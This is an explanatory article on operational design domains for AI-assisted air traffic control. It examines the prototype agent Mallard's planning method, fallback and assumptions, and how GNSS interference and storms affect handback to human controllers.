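# Operational design domains for AI-assisted air traffic control: when automation must return control to human controllers

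## What a tactical controller does and what an operational design domain is

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic flowing in an orderly way. Licensed controllers provide it, mostly using radar and radio. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to automate controllers' decisions, but according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), no system in operation does so. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and the controller decides how to resolve them.

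Several research groups now have prototypes that would also make the decisions. Designers build each prototype for stated conditions, such as a known route structure, tolerable weather, working equipment and pilots who follow instructions. These conditions make up the system's operational design domain (ODD). When any of them no longer holds, a person or another system has to take control of aircraft that are still flying at about 900 km/h.

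### One flight through a sector

En-route controllers, also called area controllers, look after flights in the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Most of their work is finding and solving conflicts, according to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online safety reference SKYbrary. Air traffic providers divide the airspace into sectors, each run by a team of two. According to Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, the planner controller arranges with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave, while the executive controller handles tactical control, which means talking to the pilots and keeping the aircraft apart.

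Before a flight arrives, the planner and the previous sector agree where and at what level it will cross the boundary. The crew then call the executive controller, who issues clearances. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines a clearance as authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under conditions specified by a control unit (reproduced in SKYbrary's *ATC Clearance*). For example, a clearance may tell the crew to climb to a particular level or fly direct to a particular point.

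A worked example in *Executive and Planner Controller*, also from SKYbrary, follows IVB995, a flight that wants to cruise at flight level 400, roughly 40,000 feet. It could get there sooner if the next sector agreed, so the planner calls that sector and gets approval. The executive waits until IVB995 has climbed above another aircraft and then clears it onto a more direct route. The executive lets it climb to level 400 only when it is also safely clear of a third aircraft. All this coordination slightly improves the climb of one flight, and Finck puts the usual load at 10 to 15 aircraft per controller.

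At each step the executive was avoiding a conflict, which is a predicted breach of the separation minimum. The separation minimum is the least distance the rules permit between two aircraft. Here it is usually 5 nautical miles (NM) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and two aircraft need to meet only one of these. An actual breach is called a loss of separation.

Under the exit agreement, the flight must leave the sector at the point and level the planner agreed with the next sector, which has arranged its own traffic accordingly. The executive tells the crew to change frequency, which completes the handover.

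When a sector has more traffic than its team can handle, the usual remedy is to split it. Finck points out that every new boundary needs more agreements and that a smaller sector leaves less room for manoeuvre. These drawbacks, together with Europe's shortage of controllers since the pandemic, make up much of the case for automation.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Two aircraft 30 NM apart have not lost separation, but they may be at risk of losing it if both are heading for the same point at the same level and the controller plans to turn one of them in a minute. That plan works only if the controller is still paying attention, the radio still works and the pilot answers promptly.

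Carvell and colleagues describe a stricter standard that NATS, the UK's main en-route provider, teaches its trainees. Trainees must *ensure* separation, which means the minimum must continue to hold even if they issue no further instructions. In one example, two aircraft are in conflict, and the controller clears one to climb only as far as 1,000 feet below the other. It then hardly matters when they cross or how slowly a pilot responds, because neither aircraft is cleared to enter the other's level.

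When NATS instructors assessed two prototype automated controllers, they failed both on safety because the prototypes had repeatedly not ensured separation, even though no aircraft lost separation under either one.

Ensured separation is probably the property that matters most to anyone who takes over a sector in mid-flow, because it gives them time to understand the situation. Without it, they have to meet deadlines that somebody else created.

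### The tools that already assist

Controllers already have several layers of automated help, which differ mainly in how far ahead they predict. Medium-term conflict detection compares flight plans and clearances and warns of conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes away, depending on the local installation. A tactical tool with a range of five to eight minutes lets the controller check whether a clearance would resolve a conflict.

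Short-term conflict alert (STCA) is a safety net that looks one or two minutes ahead. It uses surveillance data and displays a warning on the radar screen when two tracks are about to come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the European Union's air traffic research programme, expects a controller who receives an alert to assess the situation and act at once. It also notes that tuning STCA to catch every real conflict in time without raising false alarms is hardest near airports, where aircraft fly closer together and turn more often.

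The last layer is the onboard traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, well under a minute before a possible collision, issues the crew an instruction to climb or descend. Crews follow this instruction even when it contradicts the controller's, and the controller stops directing that aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. En-route control therefore already allows an automated system to override the controller, though only briefly and for a very narrow purpose.

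Data link, or controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), carries text messages between controller and cockpit. An automated system can use it instead of speech. Finck expects a machine could send its solutions to simple conflicts straight to suitably equipped aircraft, with or without a human check.

### Where the idea of a design domain comes from

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. Its standard definition is in J3016, a classification of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current wording, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". They can include weather, geography, time of day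 and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

Under the guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer who declares an ODD must show that the vehicle operates safely within the declared conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by entering a condition of minimum risk.

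Aviation used domains of this kind before it adopted the term ODD. A flight envelope, for example, is the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft must work properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) treats an ODD as the share of a product's operating conditions that engineers allocate to one part of the product. It sorts the parameters into environmental parameters, operational parameters and the health of the system itself. For an automated controller, the environmental group would include wind and thunderstorms, the operational group would include the route structure and the number of aircraft, and system health would include the state of the radar feed and the data link. The paper warns against adopting the car industry's guidance directly, because aviation has stricter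 assurance requirements and its own established engineering standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nonetheless uses the same term in the certification guidelines it is developing for AI.

### No roadside in the sky

A car that leaves its operational design domain can stop. J3016 requires a fallback that ends in a "minimal risk condition", in which the car is stable and stopped. Stopping is not always harmless. In San Francisco, a robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. The case appears in the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) as evidence that simply stopping is sometimes the wrong fallback.

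Arne Stoschek, an Airbus engineer who had earlier worked on autonomous cars, told the journalist Adam Hadhazy that flying is about ten times faster than driving and "you cannot stop if things go wrong." At 900 km/h, an aircraft in cruise covers about 8 NM a minute, which is more than the separation minimum. If a controller needs a minute to make sense of an unfamiliar screen, the traffic situation will have changed by the end of that minute.

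Edwards and Lee argue in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* that because no physical barrier protects aircraft in flight, an air traffic control system must degrade gracefully, which means it keeps working while losing some of its functions or performance. The closest en-route control comes to a safe stopping state is ensured separation, which is temporary because new flights keep entering the sector and those already in it reach the boundary and need somewhere to go next.

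One problem from automated driving does carry over to air traffic control. Brettin and colleagues imagine an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls in a remote human driver, whose radio connection then fails. The automation cannot stop the car properly because it is outside its domain, and the human cannot because the connection is lost. They propose defining the domain by the fallback, so that the car goes only where it could still bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A system that separates aircraft could have the same problem if its fallback depended on the equipment whose failure had triggered it, for example if a fallback instruction had to travel over a broken data link.

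### Who watches the boundary

European plans grade automation by what they leave to the human. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap* has four levels above today's practice.

| Level | Human role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Automation lays out the feasible options; the controller makes every decision |
| 2 | Director | Automation calculates the best solution; the controller improves it where necessary and has the final say |
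| 3 | Supervisor | The controller chooses which tasks or aircraft to delegate, oversees the automation and can override it |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Automation runs by itself under supervision and proposes a lower level when it risks leaving its design limits |

The roadmap puts Europe at level 0 in 2030, with some machine-learning support, and at level 2 by 2035. It aims for level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045. Levels 3 and 4 are therefore still only planned, and the evidence about them comes from prototypes and experiments.

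The step from level 3 to level 4 changes who must notice that the automation is reaching the limit of its operational design domain. At level 3, this is largely the controller's job. In Finck's version of a level 3 team, the automation at first handles flights that are cruising level and free of conflicts, while the controller keeps the complicated climbs and descents and any flights in conflict. A controller who dislikes what the automation is doing with a flight can cancel the delegation and take the flight back.

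At level 4, the system must recognise that it is approaching its limits, and do so early enough for a warning to be useful. A handback is a return of control that the automation starts. In the roadmap, the system "suggests" a handback, which assumes that the controller can accept it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts takeover at the limits of a system's competence as the least demanding form of effective human oversight. Even this requires the human to know the situation well enough to take control safely, and a controller who has only been supervising may not know it that well.

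### Disturbances and exits

Real traffic never matches a plan exactly, because winds shift and pilots take time to respond. A system that gave up control after every deviation would be useless. An ODD therefore has to allow for disturbances, which are deviations the system can absorb while it stays in control, and distinguish them from the conditions that require it to hand control back.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a prototype automated controller for airspace with predefined, satellite-guided routes. Mallard is designed to simulate each plan under varied winds, slow pilot responses and fifteen minutes without radio contact, and to accept only plans that keep aircraft separated in all of these cases. But in severe weather, during system failures, or when the route structure no longer holds, control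 would revert to human controllers or pass to a more suitable tool.

Weather and pilot behaviour both appear on both sides of that division, so the same kind of event can be a disturbance or an exit. Mallard, for example, allows for slow pilot responses but assumes that aircraft eventually comply. Edwards and Lee found much the same when they interviewed 12 retired controllers from California about what degrades their work. The same cause could have a severe effect or none at all, depending on whether controllers expected it, how suddenly it came, how long it lasted and how they responded. Causes also compounded one another. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers recalling past experience, so the study gives no thresholds. It does suggest that an ODD that lists tolerances one at a time could miss combinations, such as a thunderstorm during a data link failure.

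The car standard, J3016, treats a serious system failure and an exit from the ODD as separate triggers for the fallback, whereas Kaakai and colleagues include system health among the parameters of the domain, so a failure can be an exit. J3016 also allows a vehicle caught by sudden bad weather or hidden lane markings to run briefly outside its conditions without this necessarily counting as an exit. Software can apply such an allowance only if someone has decided how far outside is acceptable and for how long. Mallard's radio check has a time limit of this kind, fifteen minutes, and the simulation does not cover longer silences.

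## How one automated controller plans, and the limits its designers state

Agent Mallard is a useful case because its designers, Kent and colleagues, give a short list of the assumptions it depends on. Most of these follow from the way the software plans. Mallard is restricted in the directions it can send an aircraft, so it has few enough options that it can test a plan in simulation before issuing any clearance.

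Mallard is a rules-based system whose tactics were written by people, not learned by a neural network. Kent and colleagues chose rules so that controllers could follow its reasoning. They say that earlier rules-based agents were generally built on the assumption that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar situation would be safe, and rarely checked how it would affect other traffic a few minutes later. NASA researchers had combined such agents with simulation, but only to study procedures offline. Mallard runs simulations as part of deciding what to do.

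### Motorways in the sky

In conventional airspace, a controller can turn an aircraft onto any heading. Steps of 5 degrees give 72 headings, and there are about 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. If any heading can be combined with any level, one aircraft has 1,440 options and a pair has about two million.

Systemised airspace removes most of these options. Aircraft follow predefined, satellite-guided routes with fixed spacing, which NATS calls "motorways in the sky". The navigation system corrects continuously for wind, so an aircraft stays close to its route. The main uncertainty is when it will reach a given point. Mallard only has to choose a lane, a level and sometimes a speed.

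In a simulated training sector, Kent and colleagues drew an extra lane on each side of every route, 3.5 NM from the centreline. These lanes follow the route's bends, so the two outer lanes stay 7 NM apart on the map. The lanes rely on the RNAV 1 navigation standard, which requires aircraft to stay within 1 NM of their route for at least 95% of the flight time.

Airspace of this kind exists in only some of the places where area controllers work. The UK's first large systemised network opened in March 2023 over Wales and southwest England, between 7,000 and 24,500 feet (NATS, 2023). Above that is free route airspace, where airlines choose their own path between an entry point and an exit point. In the longer-term plans NATS describes in an undated post, aircraft would also cruise on free routes. Mallard's designers use cruising levels such as 33,000 feet in their examples. As UK airspace is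 now organised, much of the traffic at those levels would be outside Mallard's ODD even in normal conditions.

### From an efficient plan to a safe one

Mallard repeats its planning cycle every few seconds. It takes in the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes. For each aircraft, it builds the plan that would suit that flight if there were no other traffic. In this plan, the aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route, and descends as late as possible while still meeting the exit agreement with the next sector.

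It then simulates all these plans together, up to an hour ahead, in a digital twin, a simulation that predicts what aircraft will do from the state of real or training airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the London Area Control Centre's airspace. The twin produces climbs and descents from models trained on past flights, so the same plan can run several times with different but plausible results. An agent receives only the forecast wind, while a separate "true" wind moves the aircraft. A simple simulated pilot adds a delay before each response.

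Besides testing each plan against varied winds and slow pilots, Mallard simulates a loss of radio contact, in which every aircraft in the sector continues along its lane for 15 minutes without further instructions. If two of them would lose separation in that time, Mallard treats it as a conflict, even if a later clearance would have kept them apart. This comes close to the ensured separation that NATS instructors demand from trainees, although it covers only 15 minutes.

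A plan consists of small steps, each with three parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = \langle C_{\text{trigger}}, A, C_{\text{completion}} \rangle$$

Here $A$ is a clearance, $C_{\text{trigger}}$ is the condition for issuing it and $C_{\text{completion}}$ is the condition that shows the aircraft has carried it out. Most conditions describe geometry instead of clock time. A step might be "return to the centreline once the two aircraft have passed each other". If a headwind slows one of them, the clearance is issued later. The completion condition also lets the software detect when a pilot has not started a climb. If a trigger never comes true, the aircraft would miss its exit agreement, so the simulation marks the plan as unsafe and Mallard plans again.

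### A head-on conflict

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level on the same route, and the simulation shows them losing separation. Mallard classifies the conflict by the pair's vertical movement (four types), relative heading (three) and relative speed (three), which makes 36 classes. This conflict is level and head-on, between aircraft of similar speed. Mallard then finds the step in each plan that causes the conflict, here "follow the centreline", and changes only that step, leaving the later descents as they were.

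The highest-ranked solution is for both aircraft to change lane. Each moves 3.5 NM to its own left. Because they are flying in opposite directions, this puts them on opposite sides of the centreline, in lanes 7 NM apart. If each aircraft strays 1 NM towards the other, they are still 5 NM apart, which is exactly the separation minimum.

Mallard simulates the whole sector again with this change. If no conflict remains, it keeps the plan, issues each clearance when its trigger is met, and can return both aircraft to the centreline after they have passed each other. If an aircraft lost radio contact halfway through, it would still be on a known lane leading to the next point on its route. Under conventional control, an aircraft that loses contact after a turn may continue on that heading into other traffic or out of the sector.

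The lane change has to start early. Aircraft already have a function for flying parallel to a route, and they normally move onto the parallel path at an angle of 30 degrees, according to SKYbrary's *Parallel Offset*. At 8 NM a minute, moving 3.5 NM sideways takes just under a minute, not counting the turns or the pilot's response time. In that time, the two aircraft get about 12 NM closer to each other.

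Kent and colleagues write that RNAV 1 "guarantees" the 5 NM. That is too strong, since a 95% standard allows larger errors in the other 5% of flight time. Real aircraft do much better than the standard, though, and there is a regulator's calculation to compare with the 7 NM. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN)* (2022) uses NATS measurements of how far tens of thousands of real flights strayed from their routes. From these, NATS worked out how far apart two routes must be for ordinary navigation error to cause no more than one loss of separation per 100,000 hours of operation in a sector. With a 5 NM minimum, the answers for en-route airspace are:

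| Layout of the two routes | Same direction | Opposite directions | Is 7 NM enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and parallel | 5.8 NM | 6.2 NM | Yes |
| Turning together, under 25° | 6.3 NM | 6.6 NM | Yes |
| Turning together, 25–35° | 8.5 NM | 9.0 NM | No |

The lanes have some room to spare on straight sections and gentle bends, but they are too close on sharper ones. Aircraft start a turn before they reach the corner and cut inside it by an amount that depends on their speed and bank angle, so their flight paths may not stay 7 NM apart even though the lanes on the map do. Mallard's simulation might reveal this problem if the twin reproduces turns accurately, but Kent and colleagues do not discuss it. A limit on the angle of the bend would be easy to add to Mallard's ODD.

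The regulator's figures also leave out crews who follow another aircraft's instruction, failed navigation equipment and pilots who steer around a storm without saying so. They apply only where a controller has time to monitor all the traffic and can step in, so they cannot justify leaving the lanes unwatched.

Many operators may also be unable to enter a 3.5 NM offset. The Civil Aviation Authority reports flight-simulator research by NATS with twelve airlines and other operators, only one of which said it could enter an offset that was not a whole number of miles. Mallard's lanes would probably have to be added to aircraft navigation databases as separate routes, or moved to 4 NM.

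### When one change is not enough

Moving two aircraft out of each other's way can put one of them in the way of a third. Mallard therefore looks for a plan that works for the whole sector, although each of the ranked tactics in its library deals with two aircraft at a time.

| Rank | Strategy | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lateral separation | Both move to a lane on the same side, as in the head-on case |
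| 2 | Descent | One goes below the level of the conflict |
| 3 | Climb | One goes above it, if the lower level is not free |
| 4 | Exchange levels | They separate sideways, pass each other vertically and rejoin their route |
| 5 | Match speed and trail | One follows the other on the same track at a controlled speed |
| 6 | Additional strategies | Variants of the above and other tactics |

The order can change with the type of conflict. For example, when one aircraft is catching up with another, speed control or a temporary lane change comes first.

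Mallard starts with the earliest conflict, since solving it may remove later ones. It applies the first suitable strategy and simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains, it solves the earliest one left, and continues to a depth of three changes. If there is still a conflict, it backtracks, undoing the most recent change and trying the next strategy instead. The search ends with the first plan that keeps every aircraft separated, even if a slightly shorter route was possible. To prevent loops, Mallard may not reverse a change while its cause remains. For example, an aircraft that has moved right to avoid another can move further right, but it cannot come back until the two have passed.

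The depth limit also restricts how much traffic the system can handle, although Kent and colleagues do not describe it that way. Their algorithm, as printed, abandons any branch that still has a conflict after three changes. Four unrelated conflicts within the hour could therefore make the search fail, even if each had an easy solution, unless one change happened to clear two of them. They chose the depth during testing and say it could be as large as necessary. But with five strategies for each conflict, a full search can involve 156 different plans at depth three and 781 at depth four.

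Mallard has to simulate each plan, which takes time. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. One simulated hour would then take 72 seconds, or 18 at best, and Mallard needs several versions of that hour for every plan. That seems too slow for a cycle that repeats every few seconds. Kent and colleagues report no computing times, but they suggest testing several strategies at once on modern processors, which would help. The obvious alternative is to plan less far ahead, but that can make an agent perform worse. The team behind the wider research project told CANSO, the air traffic industry's trade association, that they had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so that it could keep up with a real-time examination. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed the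 examination.

### What Mallard does when it finds no plan

If the search runs out of options, Mallard looks for an unoccupied flight level for each of the two aircraft in conflict, sends them there immediately, and alerts the human controller at the same time. This fallback gives up on fuel economy and the exit agreements. Kent and colleagues count any use of it as a failure in their tests and describe it as an attempt to approximate a reasonable recovery.

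The fallback is the least developed part of the design. Everywhere else, the design simulates a plan before committing to it, but the printed algorithm has no step that simulates the fallback. The search will usually have already tried a descent and a climb for the same pair without finding a plan that worked for the whole sector. The fallback can succeed where those failed mainly because it only has to separate the two aircraft now, leaving the rest of the hour to someone else.

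It is also odd that the fallback, as written, moves both aircraft immediately, however far off the conflict is. Mallard looks up to an hour ahead, so it could fail to find a solution to a conflict that is still 40 minutes away, when a controller would have plenty of time to think about it. Instead, the controller gets the alert together with two aircraft at unplanned levels and two exit agreements to renegotiate with the next sector. It would be better to vary the response with the time available and keep the immediate change of level for imminent conflicts.

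### The stated assumptions

The fallback deals with traffic that Mallard cannot solve while everything else is normal. For conditions that are not normal, Kent and colleagues give a separate list. They assume that:

- aircraft comply with the clearances they receive and maintain RNAV 1 performance;
- the lanes remain geometrically valid and suitably spaced;
- conditions are nominal, with no severe weather, no system failures and nothing that invalidates the structure of the airspace.

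The end of the third item repeats the second, so the list amounts to four conditions: compliant aircraft, valid lanes, tolerable weather and working systems. If they fail, the design "would not be applied as-is", and a controller or a tool better suited to free routing would take over. The example given is widespread weather bad enough to force aircraft off the fixed routes.

Kent and colleagues also list limits on what Mallard can do. It works on pairs of aircraft, so it may not be able to handle dense clusters. It cannot invent manoeuvres that are not in its library. Its decisions also depend on the twin, so poor data or a bad model would lead to poor clearances.

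Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's most likely prediction with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in the London area. The predicted rate of descent was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would exceed the vertical separation minimum, which is why Mallard tests a plan against a range of possible flights rather than a single prediction. The twin does not yet use live radar to estimate how a particular aircraft is performing, and the evidence for its accuracy concerns the twin alone, without an agent making decisions from it.

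A sector could satisfy all four conditions and still be too busy for Mallard. A complete ODD would therefore need a traffic limit, such as a maximum number of simultaneous conflicts. Kent and colleagues acknowledge the problem with dense clusters but do not specify a maximum density.

### From a list of assumptions to a working boundary

None of the four conditions has a numerical threshold. "Severe weather" specifies no wind speed or storm size, and "system failures" specifies no maximum age for radar data. It is also unclear how much of the airspace an exit affects. If a thunderstorm blocks one lane, Mallard might lose that lane, that route or the whole sector, and the controller's workload would be very different in each case.

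The design also has no monitor for the domain as a whole, only checks that cover parts of it. Completion conditions can reveal an aircraft that is not complying, and a failed search reveals traffic that is too difficult. Other exits from the domain could go unnoticed. If the lanes in the software no longer matched the lanes that aircraft were flying, or if the radar data were stale, the simulation would still run. It could well find no conflicts, and Mallard would keep issuing clearances based on incorrect information. This is probably the most serious gap, because Mallard's main safety check uses the same data and assumptions that would have failed.

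There is also no procedure for the handback. Kent and colleagues do not say how much warning a controller would get, or whether Mallard would keep working while the controller studied the traffic. The communication test suggests the controller might have 15 minutes, a long time in air traffic control, because a plan that passes it should keep the aircraft apart for that long without further instructions. That might well hold if Mallard's own computer or the data link failed, since the aircraft would still be following valid lanes in reasonable weather. If a storm drove them off the lanes, the controller could no longer rely on having 15 minutes, and would need help most.

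A controller who takes over also inherits half-complete manoeuvres. For example, two aircraft may be flying in offset lanes until a trigger brings them back. Kent and colleagues propose a simple display of every planned path and the points where clearances are due, which should make such manoeuvres easier to see. They have built prototypes but have not yet measured how well controllers can use them.

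How much controllers would already know about the traffic at handback depends on their role beforehand, which the design leaves ambiguous. Mallard issues clearances itself in the planning cycle, but the proposed display shows clearances waiting for the controller to review and issue, and the stated aim is to support controllers, not replace them. A controller who approves every clearance will know the traffic better than one who only watches. Even without Mallard, fixed routes shift controllers towards watching. Cebola (2021), writing as NATS's director of human factors in *Performance Based Navigation (PBN) Routes*, expects controllers on such routes to do much less tactical control. One of the main difficulties Cebola sees is keeping them involved enough to take over when something goes wrong.

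### How little had been tested

Mallard was still under development when Kent and colleagues published its design in January 2026. They had shown working UK controllers and instructors the conflict classes, the ranked strategies and some example scenarios. The controllers found that the logic broadly matched their own reasoning, and they suggested changes to the rankings. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the designers chose the situations in which participants judged the manoeuvres, and the paper does not give the number of participants or situations.

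The simulator tests were also limited. They used a few exercises with isolated conflicts from Machine Basic Training, the version of the NATS trainee course that Carvell and colleagues adapted for automated systems. In the twin, Mallard could detect these conflicts and solve them without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues had not yet run the full course, in which each exercise lasts about half an hour and several conflicts can develop together. They report no success rate and do not say how often Mallard needed its fallback. Their list of finished components omits the backtracking search, although some version of it must have run if they chose its depth during testing.

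They describe no test in which one of the four conditions failed and a controller had to take over. Such tests are not easy to run in the twin, since Pepper and colleagues still had to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied two other agents, Hawk and Falcon, in the project's more recent work with controllers, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

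## The four assumptions compared with what happens in real airspace

Mallard depends on valid lanes, tolerable weather, working systems and aircraft that comply. Each of these conditions sometimes fails in real airspace. Satellite navigation, which guides aircraft along the lanes, now fails for some flights every day. Whether a failure is dangerous depends largely on how soon someone notices it and how long the traffic then stays safe.

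Diedrich's *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student thesis that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published in January 2026, estimates the time needed using averages from earlier studies. A controller takes 3 seconds to notice an alarm, 2 to decide and 11 to instruct the crew, and the aircraft takes another 151 to complete the manoeuvre. Diedrich adds 120 seconds so that the manoeuvre ends before the short-term conflict alert would normally sound. The total is 287 seconds, or nearly five minutes, in which an aircraft in cruise covers 38 NM. This is a rough estimate for one conflict, and the time for the manoeuvre varies widely.

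### What a 95% standard does to a 5 NM margin

Mallard's 7 NM lane spacing leaves at least 5 NM between two aircraft if neither strays more than 1 NM towards the other, but RNAV 1 requires that accuracy for only 95% of the flight time. If two aircraft just meet the standard and their errors are independent, at least one is more than 1 NM off track about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

Most of that time is still safe, because an aircraft may stray away from its neighbour, or the neighbour may be well inside its own limit. The standard does not say how far an aircraft may stray during its 5%, so any estimate of the risk needs an assumption about large errors. As an illustration, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then the standard deviation for one aircraft, $\sigma$, and for the gap between two are:

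$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1.96} \approx 0.51 \text{ NM}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 0.72 \text{ NM}$$

The gap falls below 5 NM when the two errors together use up the spare 2 NM:

$$P(\text{gap} < 5) = P\left(Z > \frac{2}{0.72}\right) \approx 0.003$$

Two such aircraft flying side by side would be too close for about ten seconds in every hour. Two aircraft flying the same way at the same speed could be exposed to this risk for much longer than head-on traffic, which is exposed only for the few seconds in which the aircraft pass.

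The NATS measurements behind the regulator's spacing figures showed that real aircraft keep to their routes much better than this. The case for 7 NM therefore depends on measured performance, and an ODD should state the performance it relies on. The case also assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true when many aircraft lose the same signal.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming overwhelms satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and may continue to treat it as valid. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) dates a significant increase in such incidents to August 2023, particularly on flights over or near conflict zones.

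RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents of satellite navigation (GNSS) interference in 2024, with 700 to 1,350 flights affected each day. It also cites a finding by the airline association IATA of a 193% increase between 2023 and 2025 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) reports that Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights between January and April 2025, and that interference affected more than 27% of flights in their region in April.

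GPS interference also occurs closer to the UK airspace modelled by Mallard's digital twin. On 9 November 2026 it affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an analysis by the aviation data site Hexbird, puts the number at about 80 aircraft in 19 minutes and the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. A public map that summarises interference by day showed nothing unusual, so a control centre that relied on daily maps would have missed the event.

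An aircraft that loses the satellite signal may still stay in its lane. Many airliners can navigate by ground beacons or by inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movement but drift over time. At an illustrative drift of 2 NM an hour, an aircraft would use up its 1 NM allowance in half an hour, so it could get through a 19-minute interruption. Some aircraft navigate only by satellite. Felux et al. (2023) searched flight plans for these aircraft because their crews might need a controller to guide them by radar.

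Spoofing is the greater danger to a lane-based system. The autopilot may follow the false position and steer the aircraft off its lane while the cockpit display shows it on track. Aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position to the ground, so a surveillance system that uses only these broadcasts would show the same error. Radar measures position separately, so a growing difference between the radar and broadcast positions is good evidence of spoofing.

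Jamming is easier to detect, because each broadcast includes a navigation integrity category (NIC), a code for how far the position can be trusted. A value of 7 means the error should be below about 0.2 NM, and 0 means no limit on the error is known. If several aircraft in one area drop to 0 within a minute, jamming is the likely cause. Pilots' reports are a poor substitute, because the pilot reporting ratio was only 2.6% to 8.1% in monitoring data up to May 2026 presented by ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency.

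The effects can outlast the interference by hours. ICAO also presented an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast a NIC of at least 7 once they left the affected area, but about 10% still broadcast 0 when they reached oceanic airspace on the other side of Europe. An automated system could therefore receive an aircraft with unreliable navigation in a sector with no interference. It would need to check each aircraft's navigation on entry as well as monitor the sector for interference.

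None of these signals gives warning before the interference starts, but neighbouring centres could provide some. The safety agency EASA and the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol plan to pool their monitoring into a shared picture of interference across Europe, according to AIN's *EASA and Eurocontrol Publish GNSS Joint Action Plan* (2026). If that picture is updated quickly enough, a sector could stop relying on lanes before the affected aircraft arrive.

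The safest first response is probably to separate aircraft by level. Altimeters measure air pressure and do not need satellites, so 1,000 feet of vertical separation still works when the lanes become unreliable. Mallard normally ranks a lane change highest for a head-on conflict, so during interference it should rank lane changes lower or exclude them, even if the automation stays in control.

### How a storm turns lanes into free routing

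A crew that sees a storm on the aircraft's weather radar asks to fly around one side of it. The controller checks the traffic on that side and approves the deviation, or offers the other side or a different level. The crew then decides when the aircraft is clear of the weather and can return to the route.

Mallard's lanes are too close together to help with this. Suppose a storm is 5 NM across and crews want to stay 10 NM away from it. They would avoid a strip 25 NM wide, but the centreline and its two outer lanes span only 7 NM. A storm in the middle of the route would close all three lanes, so weather closures in Mallard would only make sense for whole stretches of route.

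Once an aircraft leaves the route, much of Mallard's method no longer applies to it. It needs a heading, which brings back the large number of options that the lanes were meant to remove. The 15-minute radio check no longer works either, because the aircraft has no lane to continue along. The next crew may choose to pass the storm on the other side, and the two flights may then cross behind it. Aircraft still in their lanes may also conflict with one whose path depends on what its crew see ahead.

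SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) contains several invented scenarios for CODA, a planned digital assistant for en-route controllers. In one, a controller is working on two conflicts when a crew asks to avoid storm cells to their left, and six more aircraft are about to call. The assistant offers to handle their first contact and sends each a data-link message telling it to follow its filed route and maintain its level. This saves the controller time, but the filed route may lead into the storm, so an instruction that is safe on a clear day would need a weather check first.

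In another hypothetical scenario, a storm intensifies and the assistant starts to return control, but a technical fault interrupts the handback. The controller does not realise that the transfer is under way and concentrates on a conflict elsewhere. The assistant detects this by tracking the controller's eyes, takes back the routine tasks and explains the storm again. This recovery works only because the assistant can still do useful work after it has begun to withdraw, so a real system would need to be able to operate a little beyond the point at which it asks for help.

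The warning time depends on which signal starts the handback. A forecast several hours ahead can show that storms are likely in a region, which is enough to arrange staff or limit traffic but too vague to justify closing a particular route. Forecasts that use radar images to project the movement of existing storms can be useful for about an hour, although a new storm may grow across a route within 20 minutes. A crew's request may come when the storm is 40 to 80 NM ahead, which is only 5 to 10 minutes' flying. These round numbers are illustrative, and the real ones vary with the season, region and type of storm.

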